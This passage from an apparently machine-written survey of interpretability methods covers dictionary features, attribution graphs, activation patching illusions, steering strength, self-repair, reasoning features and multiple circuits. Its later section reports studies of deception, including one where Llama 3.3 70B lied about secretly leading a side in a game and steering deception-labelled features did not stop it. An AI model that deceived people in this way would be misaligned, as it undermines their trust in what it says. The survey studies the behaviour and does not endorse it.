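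Tests on rhyming couplets supported only part of the hypothesis. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and activated those for a different rhyme. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, while the best model's success rate for ordinary rhyming was about 60 per cent. This is reasonable evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from lines the models had written with and without this intervention, then asked the models to supply a last word while still steering them towards the new rhyme. The models found the new rhyme equally often in both cases, so the altered lines did not lead up to it any better than the original ones.

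A success on this test is stronger evidence because the test can fail, but the failure is harder to interpret than a success would have been. The researchers selected rhyme features with an automatic rule that, by their own account, missed a fair number of them, and editing an incomplete set may not fully change a plan. Maar and colleagues, who steered without a dictionary, report backward planning in all the open models they tested, including models from the Qwen-3 family, though they used a different measure.

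### Two digits and a failed prediction

Addition allows more exact predictions. In the graph for "calc: 36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku computes the answer along separate paths. One works out the last digit from the 6 and the 9, another estimates the size of the sum, and the two combine to give 95. Ameisen and colleagues suppressed each group of features by reversing the sign of its activation. Suppressing the features for either last digit disabled the whole last-digit path and left most of the size path intact. Suppressing the size features did the opposite.

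With the features for "ends in 6" suppressed, the model confidently answered 98. The tens digit was still right, and the last digit was what 9 plus 9 would give, as if the remaining 9 had replaced the missing 6. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for "ends in 9" should have given 92, because 6 plus 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues report both results and caution against reading much into such patterns.

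Both answers fit the graph's prediction that the last digit will be wrong and the tens digit will be right. The more specific idea, that the model doubles the remaining digit, correctly predicted only one of the two answers. If the last digit had been random in both cases, at least one match would have occurred 19 per cent of the time by chance, so the 98 is hardly evidence for this idea, though someone who had seen only the first experiment might well have believed it.

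A later test checked a specific prediction on a very different text. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was also active in lists of academic references, including a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, published in 1995. The journal's volume numbers count from 1959, so the year of publication is 1959 + 36. Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for adding numbers that end in 9 and 9, and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Suppressing the original feature had only a weak direct effect on the output. Most of its influence passed through later features for the sum, and the original model's layers could have contradicted this part of the prediction. As with the earlier edits to this feature, the result would be the same if it represented the sum instead of the pair of digits.

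*DifFRACT* (2026) found a similar mixture of success and failure in FLUX, a model that generates images from text. The study used transcoders to find features for number words and amplified those features on prompts that asked for five objects. People counted the objects in each image without knowing which edit, if any, had produced it.

| Amplified feature | Average number of objects |
|---|---|
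| None | 5.31 |
| "three" | 4.33 |
| "four" | 5.49 |
| "five" | 6.44 |
| "seven" | 8.05 |

A larger number word always gave more objects, but the average number of objects never matched the word. The features therefore affect quantity in the right order without setting an exact count. A researcher who checked only whether "seven" gave more objects than "three" would have missed that the counts were inexact.

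*DifFRACT* also includes two kinds of control that most studies of language models lack. In one experiment, the researchers suppressed a feature that the graph ranked as the main source of reflections in water and mirrors. The reflecting surface stayed intact in 86 per cent of the images where the reflection disappeared or faded. When they applied the same amount of suppression to two features that the graph ranked as unimportant, none of the 85 images changed. In another experiment, the graph predicted that an edit would have no effect, because the object was already on the side of the picture that the edit pushed it towards. The layout stayed the same in 97.5 per cent of images. Correct predictions of no change strengthen the premise about artifacts, because a disruptive edit would tend to change images even where the graph predicted no effect.

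### Every feature instead of the best ones

Researchers choose case studies in which they found something interesting. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their published examples as successes from a biased sample. These examples can show that certain mechanisms exist, but not how often a graph is right.

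Ameisen and colleagues tested the predictions of their attribution graphs on 20 prompts. They ablated every feature in each graph and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. A feature's total influence in the graph, counting all indirect paths, predicted the size of this change better than its direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation. This is useful evidence for the graphs' ranking of features, because the outcome does not depend on the dictionary.

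They also compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the actual effect of ablating the first on the second. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree exactly and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.72. So the graphs rank the effects fairly well, but the figure probably overstates their accuracy somewhat. The influence scores have no sign, so the researchers compared only the sizes of the effects, and the two could still appear to agree when a feature that the graph showed as an activator actually suppressed another. Each edit also covered the feature's own layer and the next two, where the direct effects are nearly automatic.

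The most general test compares the local replacement model directly with the original 18-layer model, without using a graph. The researchers made the same small change to both models, with attention patterns frozen, and compared their responses at each later layer. One layer after the change, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. At a cosine similarity of 0.8, rescaling the replacement's response can't reduce the error below 1 − 0.8², or 0.36, so the response at this layer was about the right size and nearly all of the error came from its direction.

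The match got worse with each additional layer. The direction of the response drifted gradually, but its size became very inaccurate. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the size errors arise because the local replacement model keeps the normalisation denominators fixed. Larger dictionaries were slightly worse in direction and clearly worse in size, even though they had lower reconstruction error. Single-layer transcoders gave broadly similar results, but their errors grew slightly faster over many layers.

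The case studies and the systematic test set different standards, which may explain why these figures seem hard to reconcile with the case studies' success. In the case studies, the researchers edited whole groups of features, often by large amounts, and checked whether other groups and the output moved in the expected direction. The systematic test checks whether the replacement predicts the full response of thousands of numbers. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their descriptions may be accurate at a very coarse level, with much worse predictions for effects many layers away.

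Defenders of sparse decompositions use the aggregate results mainly to judge how plausible a hypothesis is before anyone tests it. An edge between features in neighbouring layers is fairly likely to be right. A claim that a feature near the beginning of the model acts on one near the end through several intermediate steps is less likely to be right, and a general increase or decrease in the answer's probability would add little support. That claim needs a test that predicts a specific answer, such as "Sacramento" or "1998".

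## Interventions that push the model into abnormal states

The argument for testing on the original model assumes, in addition to its four premises, that an edited model still works as it normally does. The original layers compute the result of an edit, but they may compute it from an activation that no text would produce. In that case, the output "Sacramento" would show what those layers can do, but would be weaker evidence about how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers an ordinary question about Dallas.

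### A patch that works through an unused route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that an intervention can have exactly the predicted effect through a route that the model never uses. They studied subspace patching, in which a researcher replaces only the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction, using the value from another prompt. If **v** is a direction of length one, patching from prompt A into prompt B gives

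$$\mathbf{x}_B' = \mathbf{x}_B + (\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x}_A - \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x}_B)\,\mathbf{v}$$

Suppose the activation has two entries. One, the disconnected entry, is 1 on prompt A and −1 on prompt B, but no later layer reads it. Later layers read the other, the dormant entry, but it is 0 on every ordinary prompt. The activation therefore contributes nothing to the difference between the model's answers to A and B.

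A researcher now patches along the diagonal, **v** = (1, 1)/√2. The projections onto **v** are 1/√2 for A and −1/√2 for B, so they differ by √2, and the patched activation is

$$(-1,0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1,1) = (-1,0)+(1,1) = (0,1)$$

The later layers now receive a 1 where they have always received a 0, and the output changes. If it moves towards the answer for A, the researcher will conclude that the diagonal encodes the difference between the prompts. Yet patching either the disconnected entry alone or the whole activation gives (1, 0), which has no effect, and patching the dormant entry alone replaces 0 with 0. Only patching along the diagonal changes the output, because it combines the disconnected entry, which differs between the prompts, with the dormant entry, which can affect the output.

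The diagonal mixture also has the largest effect. Patching along a direction (cos θ, sin θ) sets the dormant entry to 2 cos θ sin θ = sin 2θ, which is largest at 45 degrees. A method that searches for the direction with the largest effect will therefore tend to find the diagonal.

Makelov and colleagues also built a toy network in which a third entry carries the signal. It turns an input *x* into the hidden activation (*x*, 0, *x*) and outputs twice the second entry plus the third. Patching the third entry from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives an output of 5. Patching along the diagonal of the other two entries instead gives the hidden activation (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. A researcher therefore can't tell from the output which of the two patches changed the entry that the network uses.

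They found the same effect in GPT-2 small, on sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and break off after "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model should continue with "Mary", and it uses information about which name came first to do this. The researchers looked for this information with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a direction that, when patched, has the intended effect on the output. They applied it to an MLP layer that earlier work had found to contribute little to the task. The layer has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its neuron activations can't affect later computation.

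DAS nevertheless found a direction that reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured as a difference in logits, by 46.7 per cent. After the researchers removed the disconnected part of this direction, it reduced the preference by only 13.5 per cent. Patching all the layer's neurons slightly increased the preference. By contrast, a direction in the residual stream reduced it by 140.7 per cent, enough to reverse it on average. Without the part that the relevant attention heads ignore, this direction still reduced the preference by 127.5 per cent, and patching the whole residual stream reduced it by 123.6 per cent.

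Makelov and colleagues expect to find misleading directions in most MLP layers between two components that communicate through the residual stream. They found one even after replacing an MLP layer's weights with random numbers.

### Whether dictionary features can do the same

The illusion is less likely with SAEs and transcoders than with DAS. DAS selects a direction for its effect on the output, while SAEs and transcoders learn directions that help to reconstruct activations or MLP outputs. The dormant entry is zero on ordinary text, so a feature that writes to it makes the reconstruction worse unless another feature cancels the error.

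However, two features can have components along a dormant entry that cancel out. Suppose that two features are always active together with strength 1, and that their directions are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), where the first entry is disconnected from the later layers and the second is dormant. They add up to (1.6, 0), which may be a perfect reconstruction. If a researcher flips only the first feature to −1, the activation becomes (0, −1.2), and the later layers react to the dormant entry because it is no longer zero. The sparsity penalty discourages this arrangement, because a single feature along the disconnected entry would need a total activation of only 1.6 instead of 2, but training doesn't always find the solution with the lowest penalty.

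The opposite mistake may be more common with SAEs. Apollo Research's *activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues that decomposing activations is likely to give features of the activations, not the features that the model's computations use. In the example above, an SAE would likely learn the disconnected entry because it varies from prompt to prompt, but editing it would do nothing. A transcoder is less prone to this problem because it learns to predict an MLP layer's output, and so isn't trained to capture neuron activity that doesn't affect that output.

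Where the edit is made also matters. Researchers usually edit dictionary features in the residual stream or in MLP outputs. At the layer of GPT-2 they examined, Makelov and colleagues found no direction in the residual stream that all later components ignore, so they recommend searching for directions there instead of in the activations of an MLP's neurons.

The risk increases when researchers select dictionary edits by their effect, as they did in the search for persona features in GPT-4o and in choosing the range of layers for constrained patching. These searches are far less flexible than gradient descent over all possible directions, but they too favour edits that work for the wrong reason.

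### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". The group, which includes developers of DAS, regards these cases as discoveries about how networks represent information across many neurons.

Wu and colleagues mainly argue that removing the disconnected part of a direction can also discredit a good direction. In the toy network, everyone agrees that the third entry, (0, 0, 1), carries the signal. But the output weights are (0, 2, 1), so this direction splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), which doesn't affect the output, and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 using only the remainder, the output is 1.8 instead of 5.

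That result depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. If the researcher first rescales it to length one, as the patching formula assumes, the hidden activation becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5. The good direction then passes the test, but so does the misleading diagonal, because its remainder lies along the same line. This network has only one output, so only one direction in its hidden activation matters, and the test can't distinguish good directions from bad ones. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where an MLP layer outputs 768 numbers.

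Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, since the patch in the MLP layer made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2 per cent of cases. In their own experiments, a direction in the residual stream succeeded about 70 per cent of the time. They also warn that a relative change in logits can be misleading, because a fall in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a reduction of about 50 per cent. The warning is fair, but their example doesn't describe GPT-2's behaviour on this task. The model initially favoured the right name by about 33 to 1, and a 46.7 per cent reduction in the logit difference would bring the odds down to about 6 to 1.

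Their criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues also found misleading directions for facts, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, but they fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, so it may do no more than produce the other fact's answer. The experiment with names doesn't have this weakness, because Makelov and colleagues tested that direction on sentences with new names and templates.

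The remaining dispute is about what the MLP layer does. It could contain two representations of the order of the names whose effects normally cancel, so that a patch along one of them stops the cancellation. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible but think it unlikely, because the same would have to be true of a great many layers, and because random weights produce the same result. Wu and colleagues would treat the direction as a fact about the geometry of the network. Their positions are close, and Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024). On either view, a successful patch doesn't show that the model normally uses the patched direction to produce its answer.

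### Activations that no text produces

The state (0, 1) in the example is abnormal because the model never reaches it on ordinary inputs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, examined how often interventions lead to such states. They tested three methods: adding the average difference between two classes of input, replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction (without any steering), and DAS. With all three, the edited activations differed more from natural activations than two sets of natural activations differed from each other.

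An intervention can push a model into an abnormal state even when every value it uses comes from a real prompt. Suppose that a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc.

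An edit that produces an unusual activation can still support a claim about the model's behaviour if later layers ignore the unusual part. The edit is a problem if it activates what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. They illustrate this with a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B and has three hidden units, one of which is inactive on every natural input. When they add the average difference between the classes to two class-B inputs, both change to A, so a researcher who only counted changed answers would record two successes. But for one input the entire score comes from the normally inactive unit, while for the other it comes from a unit that class A normally uses.

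An abnormal state may also have different effects in different contexts. In an extension of this example, the same edit makes the model answer A in some contexts and C, a third class, in others where it would not normally choose C. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend repeating interventions in different contexts and reporting how far the edited activations are from natural ones.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether this distance gives a useful warning. They added artificial pathways to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters and made sure the pathways stayed inactive on all their test prompts. One task was to continue a sentence about a king or queen with "he" or "she". Switching the pathways off showed whether each successful edit depended on them.

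Distance from natural activations was a poor way to detect edits that worked through an added pathway. On the pronoun task, these edits were usually closer to natural activations than the genuine successes were (AUROC 0.21 to 0.46, where 0.5 is guessing). Liu and Chen think this may be because the pathways let small, ordinary-looking edits change the answer. They also ran DAS on models with pathways that pushed individual units outside their normal range, and 81 to 100 per cent of its successes on this task depended mainly on those pathways. In GPT-2, penalising unusual activity in later layers reduced this share to under 5 per cent.

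To estimate how often such failures occur, Liu and Chen examined successful edits in the unmodified models. They limited each later neuron's activity to its range on natural prompts with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference for its new answer disappeared. With the standard methods, at most 0.8 per cent of successes relied heavily on activity outside the normal range, even though some edits were several times larger than the average difference between the classes. The main exception was a version of DAS that was prevented from using the most important direction of variation in Qwen2.5-7B. On subject-verb agreement, about 30 per cent of its successes looked suspicious.

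This is fairly reassuring about simple edits, but the check missed nearly all the successes that came from the wrong mechanism when every neuron stayed within its range and only their combination was unusual. It caught at most 2.6 per cent of these, compared with 80 to 94 per cent when the added pathways pushed individual neurons out of range. The study did not test edits to dictionary features.

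### Flat regions and strong steering

Small edits can help avoid abnormal states, but they often have little effect on the model's output. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports that as one prompt's activation was gradually moved towards another's, the output barely changed within large regions and then changed sharply at the boundaries between them. Randomly initialised models had no such regions, and the boundaries were sharper with more training and in larger models.

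A possible explanation comes from the superposition hypothesis. If a model computes with more properties than it has dimensions, it must suppress the small amounts of interference between them while still responding to real signals. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this by rotating an activation towards a chosen direction while keeping its length constant:

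$$\mathbf{a}(\alpha) = \cos(\alpha)\,\mathbf{a} + \sin(\alpha)\,\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert\,\hat{\mathbf{d}}$$

Here **a** is the original activation, α is the angle of rotation, and **d̂** is the part of the chosen direction perpendicular to **a**, scaled to length one. They recorded the angle at which the activation near the end of the model had changed by more than a set amount.

Some directions came from pairs of sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". Moving towards one of these directions produced a change sooner than moving towards a mixture of two, so the model seems to be especially sensitive to the individual directions, as the theory predicts. Random directions showed no such difference, and SAE directions in Gemma 2 9B showed a weaker one.

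The model is only slightly more sensitive to individual directions than to mixtures of them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim summarise the difference with an exponent *p*, which is 2 if the model gives no preference to individual directions, and they measured about 2.3. At that value, if the model is equally sensitive to two directions, an equal mixture of them needs a push 2^(1/2 − 1/*p*) times as large, or about 5 per cent larger, to have the same effect.

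Flat regions are one reason researchers use strong edits, such as the negative multiples in the Dallas experiments. Grant and colleagues note that Lindsey and colleagues multiplied feature values by up to 15 in some experiments.

Another likely reason is that the dictionary captures only part of a concept. Suppose the model represents "Texas" with a strength of 10 along some direction, but the "Texas" features account for only 5, and the rest is in the reconstruction error or in features the researcher didn't include. Setting the features to zero leaves 5. Removing the concept entirely requires setting them to −1 times their original value, which subtracts 10.

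But if the features had accounted for all 10, the same factor would have left −10, which may never occur on real text. The researcher can't tell from the factor alone which of these happened. Measuring the edited activation along the direction and comparing it with values from ordinary prompts would help.

Very strong edits test something different from moderate ones. Raising the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum shows what the feature's direction can make Claude 3 Sonnet say at that strength, but little about what the feature does at ordinary strength.

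Large edits also make it harder to isolate one component's contribution. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan et al., 2026) proves that the measured effect of patching a component includes interactions with other components, and that these interactions scale with the distance between the original and patched activations. The interactions are negligible only where the model responds almost linearly between the two activations.

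### Self-repair

Ablation can push a model into an abnormal state too, because later layers may respond to the missing component in ways they rarely or never do on ordinary prompts. Researchers call it self-repair when later layers make up for part of the loss. For example, GPT-2 has "backup" attention heads that behave somewhat like the heads that normally copy the right name in sentences about Mary and John when those heads are ablated.

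Suppose one head adds 3 to the logit of the right answer, and a backup head adds 2, but only when the first is ablated. Ablating the first head then lowers the logit by only 1, so the head looks a third as important as it is. If the backup added 3, ablating the first head would not change the logit. Ablating both heads would lower it by the full 3. As Hu and colleagues point out, the amount of compensation varies between inputs, so an average over many prompts can hide cases where it is almost complete.

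Some compensation doesn't require a backup component. Before computing its output, a language model divides the activation by a measure of the activation's size. Suppose the activation has a strength of 6 in the direction of the answer and 8 at right angles to it. Its length is then 10, and its normalised strength in the answer direction is 0.6. Removing a component that supplied half of the 6 leaves 3, but the length also falls to about 8.5, so the normalised strength is about 0.35. An attribution graph would predict a drop to 0.3, because it freezes the denominator at 10.

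If editing a feature doesn't change the output, that is only weak evidence that the feature is irrelevant. Other components may act as a backup, or the edit may have been too small to move the activations out of a region where the output barely changes. To measure how much later components compensate, researchers can ablate the feature twice, once with those components held at their original values and once with them free to react, and compare the effects. Constrained patching, which also freezes the attention patterns, blocks some of this compensation, so its results can differ from those of an ordinary ablation.

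### Checking the size and direction of an edit

Researchers should first try an edit at a size that occurs naturally. In the Dallas experiment, this would mean giving the "California" features the values they have on the prompt about Oakland and checking whether the model still answers "Sacramento". If the answer changes only at several times those values, the experiment shows that the features can influence the answer, but not that they do so at normal strength.

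The patching illusion can occur even when the patched values are natural. Both projections onto the diagonal came from ordinary prompts, and patching still produced (0, 1). It also helps to replace the whole activation at that place with the one from the other prompt. If patching a single direction changes the answer but replacing the whole activation doesn't, as in GPT-2's MLP layer, the direction probably works through a route the model doesn't normally use. A successful full replacement doesn't identify the direction that matters, because it also changes everything else in the activation.

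Control directions show whether any edit of the same size would have had the same effect. A random direction is a weak control, as the experiments on SAE errors in GPT-2 showed. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim therefore also made control directions by averaging the differences between 30 randomly paired activations. These directions share the general pattern of variation in real text but don't correspond to a concept. Random features from the same dictionary can also serve as controls, as can features from a partly untrained dictionary, since some of those matched fully trained ones at causal editing. The control should act at the same layer and token and change the activation by the same amount.

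A researcher who tries many strengths and reports only the one that worked is selecting for effect. A dose–response curve avoids this by showing the result at every strength, from no edit to well beyond the natural range. If the model normally uses the feature, the output should start to change within the natural range. A change that begins only beyond it may come from a hidden pathway. Because of flat regions, even a genuine effect can appear as a sudden jump rather than a steady slope, so where the jump occurs matters more than the shape of the curve.

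Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plotted such curves for wealth and gender directions in Gemma 2 9B, next to a curve for random directions. At every angle, the meaningful direction had a larger effect than the random ones on at least 63 per cent of the 30 prompts. On some prompts a random edit had an equal or larger effect, so comparing them on a single prompt would have been unreliable.

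## Interventions that fit several explanations

Even an edit of natural size that acts through a route the model normally uses can seem to confirm a false hypothesis. The argument for testing on the original model holds only if a false hypothesis would probably have failed the test, and that depends on what else could have produced the effect.

Suppose a researcher gives a 20 per cent chance to the hypothesis that a feature represents reasoning, and expects steering with it to change the model's answers 90 per cent of the time if the hypothesis is true. By Bayes' rule, seeing a change raises the probability of the hypothesis to about 82 per cent if steering would change the answers 5 per cent of the time when the hypothesis is false, but only to about 27 per cent if it would change them 60 per cent of the time.

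These figures group all the alternatives together. Suppose the researcher also gives 20 per cent to a specific rival hypothesis, that the feature detects a word common in written reasoning. The change is 90 per cent likely under this rival too. The remaining 60 per cent goes to alternatives under which the change is 5 per cent likely. Once the change appears, the original hypothesis and its rival each have a probability of about 46 per cent. The other alternatives are now much less likely, but the researcher has no more reason than before to prefer the original hypothesis to the rival. Repeating the experiment on a thousand more prompts wouldn't help, because both make the same prediction.

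Comparisons with control features have the same limit. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) compares the effect of steering a group of deception-related features with the effects of steering randomly drawn groups of the same size. This shows whether the chosen features differ from arbitrary ones, but features that actually responded to fiction or to arguments might well beat the random groups too. A steering effect shows that a direction matters to the output, but not that its label correctly describes its role.

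### Features for reasoning

Several research groups have looked for SAE features that represent reasoning by comparing activations on worked-out answers with activations on other text. Steering with these features made models reason at greater length and with more confidence, according to Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* But worked-out answers also contain more words such as "wait", "but" and "let". A feature that merely detects "wait" would be more active on them, and steering with it would make the model write "wait" more often, which may lead it to reconsider its answer. The difference in activation and the effect of steering are therefore consistent with features that represent reasoning and with features that only detect particular words.

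Ma and colleagues call a feature a genuine reasoning feature only if it is much more active on reasoning than on other text, stays inactive on other text that contains phrases typical of reasoning, and stays active when the reasoning is paraphrased.

They tested this in 22 configurations, covering six open models, several layers, two collections of reasoning text and three ways of ranking features. In each, they compared 64-token pieces of reasoning text and ordinary web text, and kept up to 100 features whose peak activation differed most between the two. They then found the words that activated each feature most strongly and inserted a few of them into the web text.

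Inserting words made 45 to 90 per cent of the features more active in the 14 main configurations, counting effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations. Large effects, of at least 0.8 standard deviations, occurred in 23 to 66 per cent of features, but in only 1 to 8 per cent in the two older Gemma 2 models. For one configuration, Ma and colleagues also report activation strength. Inserting words raised the mean from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on real reasoning text, but raised the median only from 26 to 69, less than half the 144 on reasoning text. A few very active features probably dominate the mean, and for a typical feature the inserted words seem to explain only part of the difference.

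The researchers then examined features that the inserted words had not activated, up to 20 per configuration and 248 in all. For each one, Gemini 3 Pro guessed what the feature detected. It then wrote text that contained no reasoning but should activate the feature, and paraphrases of reasoning that should not activate it. It found counterexamples for every feature and classified none as a genuine reasoning feature. A further 126 features, from three other models and two other ranking methods, gave the same result.

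One feature responded to first-person planning phrases such as "First, I need to". It was active on a description of how to review a novel, and inactive on a paraphrase that contained reasoning about the accuracy of AI models but not the word "I".

### Why sparsity favours a cue

Ma and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect such features. They model the activation on a piece of reasoning as

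$$\mathbf{h} = a\,\mathbf{v}_1 + b\,\mathbf{g}$$

Here **v**₁ is a direction for a cue, such as the word "wait", that is the same in every reasoning text. The vector **g** is random and spread evenly over *k* − 1 other directions, with a squared length of 1 on average. It represents how reasoning texts differ in wording and steps. The numbers *a* and *b* set the sizes of the two parts.

Suppose that the dictionary contains all *k* directions exactly. A sparsity penalty of λ then shrinks every entry by λ/2 and sets entries smaller than that to zero. The cue keeps *a* − λ/2. The share of the other part's squared length that survives is on average at most

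$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u},\qquad u=\frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

With *a* = *b* = 1 and λ = 0.5, the cue shrinks from 1 to 0.75. If the other part is spread over 100 directions, its entries are typically about 0.1, well below the cutoff of 0.25. Then *u* is 2.5, and at most 1.4 per cent of that part remains. The sparse code therefore keeps most of the cue and almost none of the other part, even though the two were equally large to begin with. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for dictionaries that keep a fixed number of active features.

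The loss occurs even with a perfect dictionary, because representing the varied part would take many small activations. This differs from feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one.

The result assumes that the cue is the only thing reasoning texts share. If the model also had one stable direction for, say, checking an earlier step, the same calculation would preserve it. The theorem shows how a dictionary could separate reasoning from other text without containing a reasoning feature, but not that real dictionaries do so. Ma and colleagues describe the theorem's value as motivational.

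### A strict test

The count of zero out of 248 is less decisive than it looks, because few features for any concept would pass the procedure. The "starts with S" feature, for example, is inactive on the word "short". Gemini had up to ten rounds per feature, with five texts of each kind in every round, and needed only three successes of each kind. It also proposed the explanations, wrote the counterexamples and gave the verdicts. Running the procedure on features whose labels nobody disputes would help show whether any feature can pass.

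Some of the counterexamples are debatable too. Ma and colleagues count "To pack the fragile china securely, I need to wrap the plates separately" as containing no reasoning, but a feature for planning a sequence of steps should arguably respond to it. The models also processed prepared texts instead of solving problems, so the search could have missed a feature that matters mainly when a model works something out itself.

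These objections weaken the conclusion that the dictionaries contain no reasoning features. But they do little to support the earlier labels, because comparing texts and steering the model aren't enough to distinguish a reasoning feature from one that detects phrases typical of reasoning. Ma and colleagues accept that the earlier studies found directions that reliably separate the two kinds of text. They also accept that reasoning might be spread over many features, or that single features might mix cues with reasoning.

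Their own steering experiment illustrates the problem. They steered Gemma 3 12B with each of its three top-ranked features at twice the feature's maximum activation and measured accuracy on AIME (competition mathematics) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

| Steered feature | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

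Ma and colleagues summarise the results as minimal changes or degradations, but two of the features cut accuracy on GPQA by 18 and 24 percentage points. These losses could mean that the features take part in reasoning and amplifying them disrupts it. They could also mean that the model kept writing a stock phrase, or that an edit of twice the natural maximum would have damaged the model in any direction.

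### Deception features and claims of consciousness

Labels that use mental terms are especially open to rival interpretations. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, instructed language models to focus on their own focusing and then asked them about subjective experience. Most of the models claimed to have it, although they almost always denied it after control prompts. To test whether such claims were role-play, the researchers steered Llama 3.3 70B with features from Goodfire's SAE labelled as related to deception and role-play, editing two to four features together in each trial, and asked, "Are you subjectively conscious in this moment?" The model said yes in 96 per cent of 50 trials when they suppressed the features, and in 16 per cent when they amplified them.

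Berg and colleagues argue that if the models' claims to be conscious were role-play, amplifying the features labeled as deception should have produced more of those claims. They conclude that, at face value, the models may be role-playing their denials. They don't claim that the models are conscious. Their argument depends on the labels being accurate, since the result means something different if the features track something other than deception.

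An earlier study, *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), gives a reason to doubt the labels. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B play a game in which it secretly led one side and could win by lying about it. They adjusted more than 100 features with deception-related labels from Goodfire's dictionary, and none stopped the lying, even at the lowest setting. One of these features shared its label, "tactical deception and misdirection methods", with one of the six features that Berg and colleagues show individually. Adjusting features about bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas. The results suggest that suppressing the deception-related features doesn't simply make the model honest, though the samples were small and the researchers call the results preliminary.

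Berg and colleagues have some evidence for the labels. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that many people answer wrongly, the model scored 0.44 with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified. But a model can repeat a popular misconception without deceiving anyone. Comparing the two scores also can't show whether suppression improved the answers or amplification made them worse.

Even if the labels are right, the conclusion may not follow. A forum post, *How I stopped being sure*, points out that language models speak by default as if they were human, and a human who denied being conscious would usually be lying. A deception feature could therefore respond to the denial because it would usually be a lie if a human said it, regardless of what the model represents about itself.

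Another explanation is that developers train chat models to deny being conscious, and that suppressing the features weakens the effect of this training. Berg and colleagues tested this by applying the same edits to requests for violent, sexual and other content that training discourages. They found little systematic change, which doesn't rule out a partial effect. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) reports that removing safety behaviour from three smaller models raised their ratings of their own mental capacities by 2.6 points, from a baseline of 2.2 on a scale of 0 to 10. This makes the explanation plausible but doesn't show that it accounts for Berg and colleagues' result, because the models and questions were different.

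A general tendency to say yes under steering is a weaker alternative explanation. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), steered models also said yes to absurd questions, but in at most about 16 per cent of cases. Berg and colleagues found that suppression and amplification had opposite effects, and that the same edits produced no claims of experience after the control prompts. A general increase in agreement would not explain this pattern.

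The label of a direction may not predict whether an edit will increase or decrease the labeled behavior. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) describes a direction derived from responses in which a model deceived without being told to. Subtracting it at a strength of 0.5 lowered the average fabrication score from 6.2 to 2.3. At a strength of 1.5, the score rose to 35.8, although the answers became less coherent. Six random directions gave scores between 3.1 and 11.8 at that strength. Someone who tried only the weaker edit would have concluded that removing the direction makes the model more truthful.

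### More than one circuit

The same ambiguity affects claims about circuits, which are small sets of a network's parts that work together to produce a particular behaviour. Suppose two units each compute the right answer and the output is the larger of the two values. Either unit alone reproduces the behaviour, so a researcher could present either one as the circuit.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested how often several explanations fit the same network. They used networks that computed simple logical functions and were small enough to list every candidate explanation. In every case, more than one explanation satisfied the field's usual criteria. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, one circuit could have several interpretations, several algorithms could pass the same intervention tests on one network, and a single algorithm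 could match different parts of the network.

Differences between circuits may not matter. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), discovery methods can recover circuits that differ in structure but implement the same computation. If so, a claim about the computation could be true even if the list of parts is not unique. This answers the finding of several circuits but not the finding of several algorithms, which concerns the computation itself. It is also unclear how far results from such tiny networks apply to language models. Language models have many more parts that could supply alternative explanations, but also much more behaviour that an explanation has to fit.

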